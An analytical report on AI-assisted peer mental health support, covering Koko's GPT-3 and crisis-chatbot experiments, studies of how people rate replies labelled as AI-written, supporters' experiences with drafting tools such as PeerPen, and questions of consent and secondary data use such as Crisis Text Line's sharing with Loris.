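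Koko's software looked for crisis-related words in posts on platforms such as Discord and Tumblr and directed the people who wrote them to its chatbot. In the experiment, Koko randomly gave those aged 18 to 25 either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute session. The session was a scripted survey that asked about triggers, ways of coping and people to call, and included a picture of a cat, although Malwarebytes describes it as powered by AI. At the end, people received a safety plan and information about reaching a hotline.

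Among the experiment's 374 participants, those who got the session reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later than those who got only the hotline number. They were also more than twice as likely to report using the resources they had received. The results are promising, but ten minutes is a very short time in which to judge whether help has worked for someone who may be suicidal.

Participants consented only by accepting Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which few people read even when calm. Caplan called the experiment "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven method on people who might be suicidal. Morris answered that asking for more consent at that moment would have made many people leave before they got help. He has a point about long consent forms, but a single sentence and a button to go straight to the hotline would have put few people off.

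Privacy was another concern, because participants gave their age, gender identity and sexual identity. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute warned that someone could use such details to identify people even without their names.

This time, Stony Brook University's IRB considered the project and ruled that it was not human subjects research, because the university's researchers only analysed data without names. Koko had designed the experiment, recruited the participants and collected the data itself, so the ruling was not a review of how Koko treated them. The IRB made a similar ruling on *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, another study of Koko's short programmes.

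This experiment was much better science than the GPT-3 test because it had random assignment, a comparison group and published results. But its consent process may have been worse. Seekers in the GPT-3 test at least saw a label on each assisted message, while these participants could learn about the research only from the general terms.

### What Koko has done since

Koko does not appear to have published the data from the GPT-3 test or brought the drafts back. In a later FAQ, Koko says that it uses language models to detect users in distress, but that people who use its peer support will always connect with "real humans—never a bot". That would exclude a one-on-one chatbot, but not strictly a GPT-3 draft that a human supporter chose to send. The same ambiguity caused trouble in 2022.

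The organisation now focuses more on short programmes that people complete alone. In the interview *We have to reach young people where they are* (Kantor, 2025), Morris said that one of these programmes, which takes ten minutes or less, did better than its competitors on 10 of 12 measures in a trial of roughly 8,000 people. Closegap, a partner that is bringing Koko's programmes into schools, reports more than nine peer-reviewed publications about Koko's platform, including three randomised trials.

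Koko also offers a course in mental health first aid, because its users are often the first to respond when another user is struggling. The course could help peer supporters without adding AI-written text to their messages. Kumar and colleagues' test of short videos suggests that even brief lessons can be worthwhile.

Morris told Kantor that Koko was also starting partnerships with companies that run language models and companion chatbots. The aim is to direct struggling users to services such as Koko's, so that they don't rely entirely on systems not designed for mental health support. Stanford Law School's short biography *Robert Morris* lists OpenAI among the companies Koko has worked with directly.

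## Experiments on how recipients judge AI-assisted messages

When Koko's volunteers sent GPT-3 drafts, seekers received both different wording and a label that mentioned the bot, so their ratings could not show how much each mattered. Experiments can separate the two by keeping the text the same and changing the stated author, or by keeping the label the same and changing who really wrote the text. They mostly find that people like replies written by AI but rate them lower when they believe AI wrote them, a drop called the label penalty. Fewer experiments test the case that matters for peer support, in which recipients think a person used AI help. The most direct of these found about the same penalty as for replies attributed to AI alone.

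### Separating the wording from the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who recipients were told had written it. They asked people on Prolific to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Other participants replied to some of them, with instructions to make the person feel understood. Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, replied to the rest at about the same length. The researchers then invited everyone back to read the reply to their own story, telling some that a person had written it and others that Bing Chat had. This was false for about half of them.

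Recipients rated six statements such as "This response makes me feel understood", and the average became a score for feeling heard, from 1 to 7. A Korean-language statistics course, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, re-analyses the published data on 455 people. Replies that AI had really written averaged 5.74, compared with 5.17 for replies that people had written. Replies with a human label averaged 5.81, compared with 5.13 for those with an AI label. The two effects barely interacted, which means the label took away about the same amount whoever had written the text. That makes it possible to estimate the average for each of the four groups:

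$$\text{group} \approx \text{average for its text} + \text{average for its label} - \text{overall average}$$

With an overall average of about 5.47, the estimates are:

| | Recipients told a person wrote it | Recipients told AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| A person wrote it | 5.5 | 4.8 |

AI's wording raised scores by about 0.6 points, and the AI label lowered them by about 0.7. A service that labels its messages honestly can offer only two of the four combinations: AI text with an AI label, which scored an estimated 5.4, and human text with a human label, which scored an estimated 5.5. These scores are practically the same, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes the original result in the same way. With roughly 114 people in each group, though, the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about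 0.4 points.

The label lowered people's sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points, but it lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. People could feel that the responder understood their situation and still feel less close to them.

AI's advantage in wording depends heavily on who writes the human replies. In four studies from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to read a reply from a person or from AI, and all replies were truthfully labeled. When undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, AI replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.18 in a study that used human replies selected for quality, some of them written by crisis responders. The two studies used different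 situations, so the writers may not explain the whole change. Still, an experienced volunteer probably has less to gain from AI's wording than the comparison with random online participants suggests.

### AI-written replies under a human label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues studied the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. The research included nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some of them that AI was generating the reply and others that another participant was writing it, but AI wrote every reply. Each reply was different because the model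 responded to each person's own story, but random assignment makes the two sets of replies alike on average.

People who believed a person had written to them rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic and 0.43 higher on a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a class project, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a difference of 0.47 for empathy among 272 people. Zhao excluded 66 of the 348 recruits for failing an attention check, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but better models do not seem to have eliminated it.

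Rubin and colleagues also asked the model for different kinds of empathy. When a reply mainly showed understanding of the person's feelings, people rated it almost the same under either label. The AI label lowered ratings when the reply emphasised sharing those feelings or caring about the person. Zhao's results were similar. An AI label might therefore have little effect on ratings of "Keeping that up every morning sounds exhausting", but might lower ratings of "I'm so sad for you".

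Some participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately. Others were willing to wait just to have a person read their story, even if that person wrote nothing back. This is encouraging for assisted peer support, since a volunteer who uses AI can still read the post. But a volunteer who sends an AI draft without reading the post deprives seekers of something they value, however good the draft is.

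In these experiments, people learn who wrote the reply before they read it, but on a real platform a seeker might find out later. *Revealing the source* comes closer to that situation, because its participants rated the same answers to emotional problems before and after learning who had written them. At first they rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic than the human ones, but afterwards they rated the human answers as more authentic. They still found ChatGPT's more professional. The study had no comparison group that rated the answers twice without learning who wrote them, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the disclosure and how much from reading the answers again.

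### When recipients think a person used AI

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested how people perceive medical advice labeled as the joint work of a doctor and AI. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked a question on a digital health platform and received an answer. One question was about agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told one group that a doctor had written the answers, another that AI had, and a third that a doctor and AI had produced them together. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them, so only the third label was true.

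In the first study, 1,050 people rated answers labeled as coming from a doctor and AI together 0.26 standard deviations less empathic than answers labeled as coming from a doctor alone. Answers labeled as coming from AI alone were rated 0.27 lower, and the two AI labels did not differ significantly. The pattern was the same in a second study of 1,230 people chosen to represent the British population. In that study, the combined label said that a doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's answers, which is close to how draft generation works. People were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label.

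| Experiment | Stated author, compared with a person alone | Penalty in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | AI | 0.49 (feeling heard) |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | AI | 0.34 (empathy) |
| Zhao | AI | 0.47 (empathy) |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | AI | 0.27 (empathy) |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | A doctor and AI | 0.26 (empathy) |

Human involvement therefore did not visibly raise the empathy ratings of AI-assisted answers. If the same is true of peer support, a modest improvement in wording might do little good once volunteers disclose that AI helped them. HAILEY's gain in expressed empathy, 0.24 standard deviations, was no larger than the penalty for AI assistance. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that the gain would have to be larger than HAILEY's to be sure of outweighing the penalty. The penalty matters much less for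 a post that would otherwise get no reply.

Rubin and colleagues have less direct evidence. According to Wenger and colleagues, Rubin's team asked people who had received a supposedly human reply how much they thought AI had edited it. The more editing people suspected, the less empathic they found the reply. But the researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so people could have suspected AI because the reply felt hollow.

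Zhao looked for the same pattern and reported no significant effect. However, that test asked whether suspicion of outside help affected ratings differently under the two labels, which is a harder thing to detect than an effect under the human label alone. Adding two of the published coefficients gives the slope for the people who thought a person had replied:

$$-0.09 + (-0.22) = -0.31$$

Their ratings fell by about 0.31 points on a ten-point scale for each standard deviation of suspicion. The standard error works out to about 0.15, so the slope would be just significant at the 5% level. Zhao's data therefore support the original finding more than they contradict it, although, like that finding, they don't establish cause and effect.

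#### Messages between friends

In 2023, Bingjie Liu and colleagues studied friendship, in which people expect more of each other than they do of an online doctor. According to The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*, 208 participants wrote to an imaginary friend called Taylor about burnout, a conflict with a colleague or an upcoming birthday. They then received Taylor's reply and learned whether Taylor had help writing it.

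Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that participants thought their friend Taylor had made less effort with AI's help than without it. They also felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. Participants who learned that another person had helped Taylor reacted similarly, and Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports no significant difference between the two kinds of help in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness.

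This comparison suggests, though not conclusively, that people mind the outsourcing itself, whether an AI or another person does the work. If the participants were split about evenly between AI help, human help and no help, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation. It could easily have missed a smaller additional dislike of AI.

### Whether the amount or order of help matters

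Unless someone explains the difference, recipients may not distinguish between a volunteer who writes her own reply and lets AI correct two sentences and one who glances at an AI draft and sends it. In experiments with 4,976 people, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label made readers trust news headlines less, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. News is very different from emotional support, but a seeker could make the same assumption about a message labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

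A more precise label might help, but Reis and colleagues found that the penalty was no smaller when they told people that a doctor had revised the chatbot's answers. They mention other research in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would make the decisions. It is unclear whether such an assurance would make a supporter's message feel warmer, because trusting a decision is different from feeling cared for.

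The combined label in the second study also covers only the case where AI writes and a person revises. It can't show how people would judge a volunteer who wrote a draft and asked AI to polish it, or who got comments from AI and did all the rewriting herself. Rubin and colleagues found a link between suspected AI editing and lower ratings, which suggests that less AI involvement would lower ratings less, but only an experiment that assigns the amount of help could confirm this.

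The amount of AI text in a message also may not show how hard the supporter worked. Liu's later research found that people often put more effort into refining AI-assisted messages than into writing alone, according to Ohio State University's *Researcher Spotlight*. Recipients don't see that effort, but a label could describe it, for instance by saying that a volunteer read the post, started from an AI draft and rewrote most of it.

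Platforms could test this without deceiving anyone. When a volunteer had rewritten most of a draft, they could show half of the seekers the detailed label and the other half a short notice that the volunteer had used AI. Both statements would be true, and any difference in how supported the seekers felt would come from the explanation.

### Why the label might lower ratings

One explanation is that people value a message partly for the effort behind it. If so, help from another person should be as damaging as help from AI, which fits the experiment with Taylor. In *What if I Use Help for This?*, Wei, Kang and Liu argue that close relationships require sincere effort from both sides, and that someone who uses outside help may contribute less of their own effort than the other person expects.

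Wenger and colleagues' results complicate this account. Their participants knew which replies came from AI but still rated them as more effortful than human replies, by 0.78 points in the second study. Participants may have judged effort by how detailed or polished the text was rather than by how hard anyone had worked. But they chose human replies 57% to 62% of the time in the first three studies, so apparent effort can't be the only thing people want.

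Each extra point of perceived effort was also associated with a larger increase in empathy ratings for human replies (1.00 points) than for AI replies (0.59 points). These are correlations, and people may credit a reply they like with more effort. But if the pattern holds, a peer supporter who seems not to have tried could lose more goodwill than a chatbot would.

Another explanation is that AI has no feelings or experiences to share. This fits the results of Rubin and colleagues well, since the penalty appeared for replies that expressed shared feeling or care and almost vanished for replies that showed understanding. It also fits the large drop in connection that Yin and colleagues found. But it does not easily explain the penalty for people who used AI assistance, since they still have their own feelings and experiences. Readers of the medical advice may have assumed that the doctor had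 only checked the facts and that any warmth in the text came from the machine.

Doubt about sincerity would explain that penalty better. A recipient may wonder whether the supporter meant the words or just approved them. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, a researcher who worked with Rubin, warns that the more people rely on AI, "the more our words risk feeling hollow". Morris expresses much the same worry in comparing machine sympathy to an e-card.

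Sincerity and effort are hard to separate because people often take effort as a sign of sincerity, but a supporter can show one without the other. One supporter may accept an AI sentence in two seconds because it says exactly what she feels, while another spends twenty minutes improving a message to a person she doesn't care about. An experiment could describe both supporters to recipients who then read the same reply. None of the experiments above does this, so they don't show whether sincerity or effort matters more when a peer uses AI assistance.

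General dislike of AI plays some part. In the medical studies, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to advice labelled as AI. But dislike alone would probably lower every rating, and Reis and colleagues found that neither AI label made the advice seem harder to understand. Participants who thought AI was involved were also no less likely to save a link to the platform.

People sometimes prefer support from a machine. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 people on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved their wellbeing. They also expected little empathy from AI, so it exceeded their expectations more often than human supporters did.

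Assisted peer support may not get either of these benefits, because a person still reads the post and could judge the seeker, and the seeker still expects human empathy. Seekers could then be as suspicious of the volunteer's reply as they are of AI, without the privacy that makes some people prefer AI. The studies did not test this combination, but it is a reason not to assume that seekers will rate an assisted peer somewhere between a human and a chatbot.

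### How well the results apply to real support

An important strength of the experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Rubin and colleagues is that people read replies to their own experiences. Most of the others asked people to imagine themselves in a situation or to judge advice to someone else. But the people who told their own stories had joined a paid study and weren't looking for help. Their problems also varied greatly in seriousness. In the data from Yin and colleagues, one participant's partner had been badly hurt by a car, while another participant couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy a new one.

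Distress could weaken or strengthen the penalty. Someone who feels desperate may care only that an answer came, or may be especially hurt to learn that a machine wrote it. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that their results may not extend to more serious problems or longer support. They measured reactions immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the comfort lasted.

The researchers also make sure that participants notice the label. In their second study, Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people who could not correctly name the source afterwards. Many seekers on a busy forum would overlook a small notice, so the average penalty would probably be smaller there, though this would not justify a platform making the notice small.

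The course page includes ten of the replies that Bing Chat wrote and the researchers labelled as AI. Eight of them begin with some version of "That sounds like a very difficult situation". Each person in the experiment saw only one reply, so the ratings can't show how people would react to the formulaic quality that bothered Morris in Koko's drafts.

People may also expect more effort from someone they have known longer. A stranger who answers one post owes the seeker less than a close friend does, so the results about Taylor may overstate the penalty on an anonymous forum. They may be more relevant to a seeker who has talked to the same volunteer for months. The doctor in the medical studies is an imperfect substitute for a peer, because patients can value correct advice without caring what the doctor has been through. People often turn to peers because of their experience, so AI involvement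 could disappoint them more.

The high ratings that Morris reported from Koko's real seekers don't contradict the experiments, since better wording could have outweighed the label.

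## What supporters and professionals say after using such tools

Peer supporters who try AI writing tools often like having a starting point, but many stop feeling that a reply is theirs when the AI decides what it says. Mental health professionals who watched supporters use such a tool worried at least as much about the supporters' judgement as about the tool, including a habit of giving advice too soon. These findings come from interviews and single practice sessions with a few dozen people, so they are much better evidence of how people react than of how common each reaction is.

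### Trying PeerPen on a copy of Reddit

Kim and colleagues gave 15 adults in the United States about an hour with PeerPen's drafting and revising functions. Each person answered four or five real posts from online mental health communities and explained aloud why they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions. They had to use both functions for the first few tasks and could choose after that. They wrote their replies in a mock-up, which did not post them to the communities.

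Eight of the 15 mainly read these forums and rarely replied because, they said, they were uncomfortable writing supportive messages. A drafting tool might help such people reply, but they are less able than regular volunteers to judge how it would fit into the work.

Several Reddit communities declined to let the researchers recruit there because of their members' vulnerability and their existing norms about research. Some individuals objected to any use of AI to write mental health support. A few of these sceptics took part once they heard that the study would also examine the problems, while others stayed away. The participants were therefore probably more open to AI than the communities PeerPen was built for. Some forums may turn away any research, so their refusals don't necessarily reflect opposition to PeerPen.

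After submitting each reply, participants rated it from 1 to 5:

| | Whole drafts (17 replies) | Revisions (54 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Empathy | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Connection | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Practical guidance | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Safety | 4.82 | 4.74 |
| Kept the content of my original | not asked | 4.33 |
| Kept my tone and style | not asked | 4.22 |

These are people's opinions of comments they had just submitted, during a call with the researchers, so the high scores are weak evidence of quality. Kim and colleagues say the two functions clearly diverged on practical guidance, but even that gap could be chance. Its standard error, calculated from how much the ratings varied, is about

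$$\sqrt{\frac{1.07^2}{17}+\frac{0.87^2}{54}} \approx 0.29$$

The gap of 0.42 is only about one and a half times its standard error, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. The calculation also treats every reply as independent, although each person wrote several.

PeerPen's users gave the revising model 4.22 for keeping the writer's style, but crowdworkers in an earlier test gave the same model only 2.67. One likely reason is that PeerPen's users could refuse any edit that didn't sound like them, while the crowdworkers judged complete rewrites. Users' opinions still varied more on content and style than on anything else, so some felt that the revision had changed their voice.

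### What made a reply feel like their own

One participant, who was afraid of upsetting a distressed person further, called the AI's text a "launch pad". She said she had more energy to respond and felt more comfortable commenting on painful posts. Several others who mostly read these forums said they would be more willing to reply. This is encouraging, but people who have tried something new for an hour often overestimate what they will do later.

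The tool added work for other people. Two found it slow and its suggestions repetitive, and some drafts were generic or contained spelling mistakes. One woman said the text didn't sound like her or match what she would tell someone in that situation. A draft saves effort only if correcting it is easier than writing a reply from scratch.

Participants felt more like authors when they wrote first and then asked the AI for improvements. One woman who preferred this order described the work as split about evenly between her and the AI. Two men felt they were mostly cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them suggested writing something first and letting PeerPen tidy it.

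Kim and colleagues conclude that ownership of a message depends less on how much of the text the AI supplies than on who decides what to say and directs the changes. Suppose a volunteer tells a man who lost his job that she once hid being made redundant from her family. The point is still hers if the AI smooths the sentence, but if the AI drafts a general expression of sympathy and she corrects a phrase, she is closer to approving someone else's answer.

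This explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of who writes first from the effect of how much the AI writes, because a whole draft from the AI both comes first and supplies more text. An experiment could test the effect of order alone by having the AI write half of every message, sometimes before the supporter and sometimes after.

Participants also wanted finer control. They liked accepting edits one at a time, but two wanted to tell PeerPen what they were trying to say before it wrote anything, and another wanted to select the part he needed help with. Five couldn't tell where in their draft new text would appear, because PeerPen inserted it wherever the cursor was.

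Having control did not resolve everyone's concerns. The woman who disliked the tool's voice said that using it felt like "cheating the system, not really helping someone". She and another participant would have drawn on their own experience to relate to the person, which the model could not do for them.

Five participants said PeerPen gave them ideas they would not have had alone, and several noticed that it suggested asking the person questions. PeerPen did not explain the changes it suggested. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a short reason to each edit, for example that it softens an instruction, and offering a check that points out problems without rewriting anything. They tested neither idea, but both would give volunteers more to learn from than a replacement sentence does.

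### Authorship spillover

Five of the 15 participants were uncomfortable using AI to answer people in serious distress, and several said they would not do it no matter how good the tool became. The woman who called PeerPen a launch pad also feared that easy drafting could make supporters stop thinking about how the other person wanted to be treated. A forum moderator supported building the tool into Reddit but warned that a suicidal person who found out AI was involved might feel worse than if nobody had answered.

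They also expected authorship spillover, which would harm supporters who never use AI. Suppose a forum adds a drafting tool and the man who lost his job hears about it. He receives one reply that a volunteer wrote alone and another that AI drafted, and he can't tell which is which. If he believes that three in ten replies on the forum contain AI text, he has reason to think there's a 30% chance that each of these two does. He then trusts the volunteer less, even though she wrote every word herself. A better model would not solve this problem and might make the two replies even harder to tell apart.

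Participants only predicted this effect. No support seeker read the replies, and no community adopted the tool, so the study did not measure spillover. Researchers could measure it by showing people the same human-written replies, telling half the readers that the forum offers an AI writing tool, and comparing how sincere the two groups find the replies.

Rejecting a built-in tool might not protect a forum, because volunteers can already paste a post into a general-purpose chatbot. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tool inside the platform could record whether AI wrote, revised or only lightly edited a reply. This might make members less suspicious of unassisted messages, but only if they trusted the records and few people pasted in AI text from elsewhere.

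### Live suggestions for trained supporters in Singapore

*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* studied a more experienced group of 12 trained supporters, who had each done this work for between one and more than ten years. In a laboratory, they chatted with GPT-4o, which played a person seeking support. The chats lasted about half an hour on average and covered worries such as school stress and loneliness.

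After each message from the simulated seeker, the system offered three replies: an open question, an empathic response, and some reassurance or information. Supporters could use, change or ignore them. The screen also showed graphs of the seeker's emotions, but half of the supporters used these little or not at all.

Nine of the 12 Singapore supporters used the suggestions, with an average adoption rate of 29%. Of the 36 uses the researchers counted, supporters reworded a suggestion 21 times, blended several together 9 times and sent one unchanged 6 times. By contrast, the 7 Cups volunteers whom Hsu and colleagues studied sent most of the suggestions they clicked on unchanged. The two tools differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why the volunteers copied more. The Singapore supporters also knew that the researchers were recording their screens and tracking their eyes, which may have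 made them more careful than they would be at home.

Seven supporters thought the suggestions broadly matched their training. Four said the suggestions didn't fit the conversation well enough, and three found them generic or "textbook". Three complained that suggestions often arrived after they had written a reply. One worried that telling someone too early that they are not alone could make them dependent on the supporter. Another wanted the AI to take over for a while so that she could rest, which would leave the person talking only to a chatbot.

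More experienced supporters used the suggestions somewhat less, but the correlation was weak (−0.24) and, with 12 people, could easily be due to chance.

### Where supporters and professionals disagreed

A clinical psychologist, four counsellors and a medical social worker then reviewed the recordings. They gave the suggestions an average of only 4.1 out of 7 for fitting the principles of peer support or psychological first aid, a basic method of helping people in distress. But in several chats, a reviewer preferred the suggestions to what the supporter wrote. The reviewers generally approved when supporters adapted a suggestion instead of copying it.

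The professionals judged 10 of the 12 chats too demanding for the seeker, for instance because a supporter wrote long, abstract messages or asked two questions at once. They also often complained that supporters gave advice before understanding the problem, in short and long chats alike, and one counsellor thought a conversation resembled coaching. The supporters, however, said they avoided advice and tried to make the seeker feel that they were in it together. Both groups agree that a supporter should listen first, but they disagree about whether the supporters did, and the supporters may be the poorer judges of this. In the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people also rated their own understanding far more highly than an AI judge did.

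Other disagreements concern what good support is:

- **Personal experience.** One supporter told the simulated seeker, "I am just like you too", and said that she would find people to talk to. A counsellor thought this ignored how low the seeker felt. The same counsellor praised another supporter for drawing on his own experience while keeping the focus on the seeker.
- **Distraction.** When a supporter asked the seeker to think about leaves turning yellow, a counsellor warned that such distraction can suppress feelings instead of helping someone work through them.
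- **Progress.** A counsellor suspected that one supporter had mistaken polite agreement for real improvement.
- **Signs of danger.** The seeker told one supporter about wanting to "escape from all these". The professionals saw a possible sign of risk, which a supporter should explore before offering solutions.

The two groups also disagreed about whether the simulated seeker was realistic. The median rating was 5 out of 7 among supporters and 3.5 among professionals, who found the seeker too articulate and too easy to calm. The researchers' figures are more mixed than their statement that supporters consistently rated the seeker more favourably. Supporters gave the higher rating for realism in eight of the 12 chats and for human-likeness in six. When asked whether the conversation was natural, professionals said yes for eight chats and supporters for seven.

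The study takes its title from a conversation in which one supporter sounded so scripted that the reviewing counsellor wondered whether she was an AI planted to test him. He also noted that she had ignored the AI's more suitable suggestions, so the AI may have had little to do with how she sounded. His suspicion resembles the kind PeerPen's participants feared, because he knew AI was available and doubted a person's writing. But this is one case, and he might have reacted the same way if the study had not involved AI.

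Each professional reviewed two recordings, and only one professional reviewed each conversation, so the study can't show whether a comment reflects a shared professional standard or one reviewer's taste. Taste seems to have played a part. A counsellor praised a supporter for writing "I totally get how you're feeling", although the professionals more broadly advised avoiding general phrases such as "I understand".

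### Whether professional standards fit peer support

The researchers treat the professionals' views as one perspective, not a benchmark. They chose the professionals for their training in counselling, psychology or social work, not for expertise in peer support, although two also volunteered as peer supporters. Some of what professionals count as mistakes may be what seekers value in a peer. For example, sharing a similar experience can create solidarity, and a practical suggestion can feel like help.

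Culture may matter too. The researchers argue that many counselling methods come from Western psychology and favour talking openly and at length about feelings. In Singapore, where people often value restraint, someone may hint at distress and prefer a brief, practical check-in. Three of the professionals accepted encouragement, informal reassurance and limited self-disclosure as suitable for peers, so the two groups' views were closer than their disagreements alone suggest.

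The professionals' criticism is worth taking seriously for two reasons. The supporters' own training teaches many of the same principles, including listening before advising, so premature advice would fall short of their own standard. And a missed sign of suicide risk is just as dangerous whether a volunteer or a psychologist misses it.

Professional review is therefore most useful for judging danger. It is least useful for judging how personal or informal a peer should be, which seekers could judge better, but none took part. The simulated seeker thanked supporters and accepted suggestions with little resistance, so its replies didn't show whether a real person would have found the advice welcome or pushy.

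A model trained only on professional judgements may therefore flag a supporter's story about being made redundant as a mistake. A platform could let professionals set the rules for possible emergencies, and could ask seekers what they want from the rest of a reply.

### What supporters would hand over, and who answers for mistakes

Sim and Choo interviewed 20 supporters in Singapore, who judged AI more by how it would affect their workload and responsibilities than by how empathic it sounded. Besides help with phrasing and summaries, some would let AI keep a mildly distressed person engaged until a human was free. One said AI might be useful for people at one to three on a ten-point distress scale. Above three, she said, people would see the letters without taking in their meaning. Using AI this way would have people talk one-on-one with a chatbot before they reach a supporter, which is a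 much bigger step than helping the supporter write.

Supporters wanted to handle emotionally complex and high-risk conversations themselves, and did not want AI to make decisions in them. Some doubted that AI could build rapport or understand local slang. One feared that it would trick people into thinking it empathised.

Help with wording would relieve only part of peer supporters' emotional labour, the effort of managing one's own feelings while responding to someone else's. In their longer account of the interviews, Sim and Choo describe a woman who, at 17, received a classmate's suicide note without knowing where he was. She called the police, who were no use, and then kept ringing her chairperson until he took over. Being able to reach him helped her far more than a well-phrased draft would have.

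Another supporter belonged to a group that met weekly, with a therapist joining every two weeks. Members could say they were "feeling like a red today" and ask somebody to take their place. Sim and Choo suggest that AI could detect signs of strain, prompt a break or help with a handover. These proposals are untested, and volunteers could find software that monitors them for strain intrusive. Giving supporters a simple way to say they are struggling and need cover might be a better first step than an AI tool.

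Some of the work of writing replies also benefits the supporter. At least 13 of the 20 supporters had been through burnout, suicidal thoughts or mental health problems such as anxiety or depression. One said of her replies, "I said things I needed to hear myself." If AI had written them, the seeker might have received equally good messages, but the supporter might have got less out of helping. Studies that treat all writing effort as a burden would miss this loss.

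Sim and Choo argue that the duty to notice and correct the AI's mistakes stays with the supporter, so the AI shapes the conversation without being accountable for it. They do not quote any supporter on who should answer for a harmful message that AI helped to write. Suppose the AI drafts a message urging the man who lost his job to tell his wife tonight, and a tired volunteer sends it without asking whether he feels safe doing so. He would see only the volunteer's name, even though the platform chose the model.

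Sim and Choo want systems to make clear who is responsible and how supporters can get help. This is sensible because many supporters already have to decide alone when to call someone in. It would be unfair for a platform to give a volunteer a fallible tool and no supervisor, then blame her for missing its errors.

### How far the accounts agree

Supporters in all these studies accept help with wording more readily than they accept AI deciding what to say. A further study, *The Practice of Online Peer Counseling and the Potential for AI-Powered Support Tools* by Wang, Bruckman and Yang (2025), is consistent with this. According to Kim and colleagues, it examined the AI tools that peer counsellors envision and identified work that should keep relying on human judgement and experience.

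The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had all studied different people. Sim and Choo's two papers describe the same 20 people. The 12 supporters who tried live suggestions probably include some of the interviewees, because seven of them match interviewees in age group, sex, occupation and length of experience, and the studies had the same ethics approval.

PeerPen's participants talked most about authorship and sincerity, while supporters in the live chats often complained about timing. The setting may be part of the reason. Someone replying on a forum has time to edit a draft, but a suggestion in a live chat is useless if it arrives after the supporter has typed her answer.

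These studies cannot show how often supporters would use AI outside a study, because researchers gave them the tools and observed them. The hour-long sessions were also too short to show whether supporters become careless about checking drafts, learn to write better without them, or lose interest. No seeker received an AI-assisted reply, so supporters' fears of hurting people and hopes of helping more of them remain untested.

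A platform that already offers such a tool could answer some of these questions from its own records. It could compare how many posts received a first reply before and after it introduced the tool, and how often the same volunteers sent drafts unchanged in their first month and in their sixth.

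## Consent and disclosure in research ethics and law

A platform that uses AI to help volunteers answer people in distress can ask for three separate permissions. The supporter can agree to use the tool. The support seeker can agree to receive messages that AI helped write, and can also agree to have their own words sent to a model or used to train one. As of late 2026, the law mostly lets the platform decide whether to ask for these permissions. American research rules rarely apply to private companies, and the main disclosure laws are aimed at chatbots that talk to people directly.

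### Three permissions

If the volunteer answering the man who lost his job clicks a button to get a draft, she has chosen to use the tool, but that doesn't mean he wants a reply written with it. Koko's "opt-in" for supporters had this flaw.

The man might also accept help with the wording but object to the platform sending his post to an outside company, since he is hiding the job loss from his wife. A tool could respect both wishes by reading only the volunteer's reply, though its suggestions would fit his post less well. A model that runs on the platform's own machines, as Kim and colleagues intended for PeerPen, would at least keep the post from outsiders.

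A seeker's words can also be used to train a model even if the seeker never gets an AI-assisted reply. This happened to people whose threads on r/SuicideWatch helped train PeerPen's models. In the HAILEY trial, the supporters signed a consent form, but permission to use the old posts came from TalkLife.

People should be asked for separate consent to use their posts for drafting replies and for training models. A model needs a post for only a few seconds to draft a reply, but a training set may keep it for years, and it is hard to remove what a model has already learned from it. Supporters' replies are also useful training data, but a volunteer who agrees to use a tool has not agreed to have their replies used to train later models.

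### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line drew criticism for secondary use, meaning the use of conversations for something other than helping the person who had them. In 2018 it set up Loris, a company that sold software to help customer service staff write more empathetically, and shared anonymised crisis conversations with it. Politico reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line had shared the conversations, owned part of Loris and expected a share of its revenue.

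Crisis Text Line argued that it had removed identifying details and disclosed the sharing in its terms of service. The income would also have benefited texters by helping to pay for the free service. But someone texting about suicide is unlikely to read long terms, and few would guess that their conversation might help a company sell customer service software. Removing identifying details also doesn't show that people would have agreed to this use.

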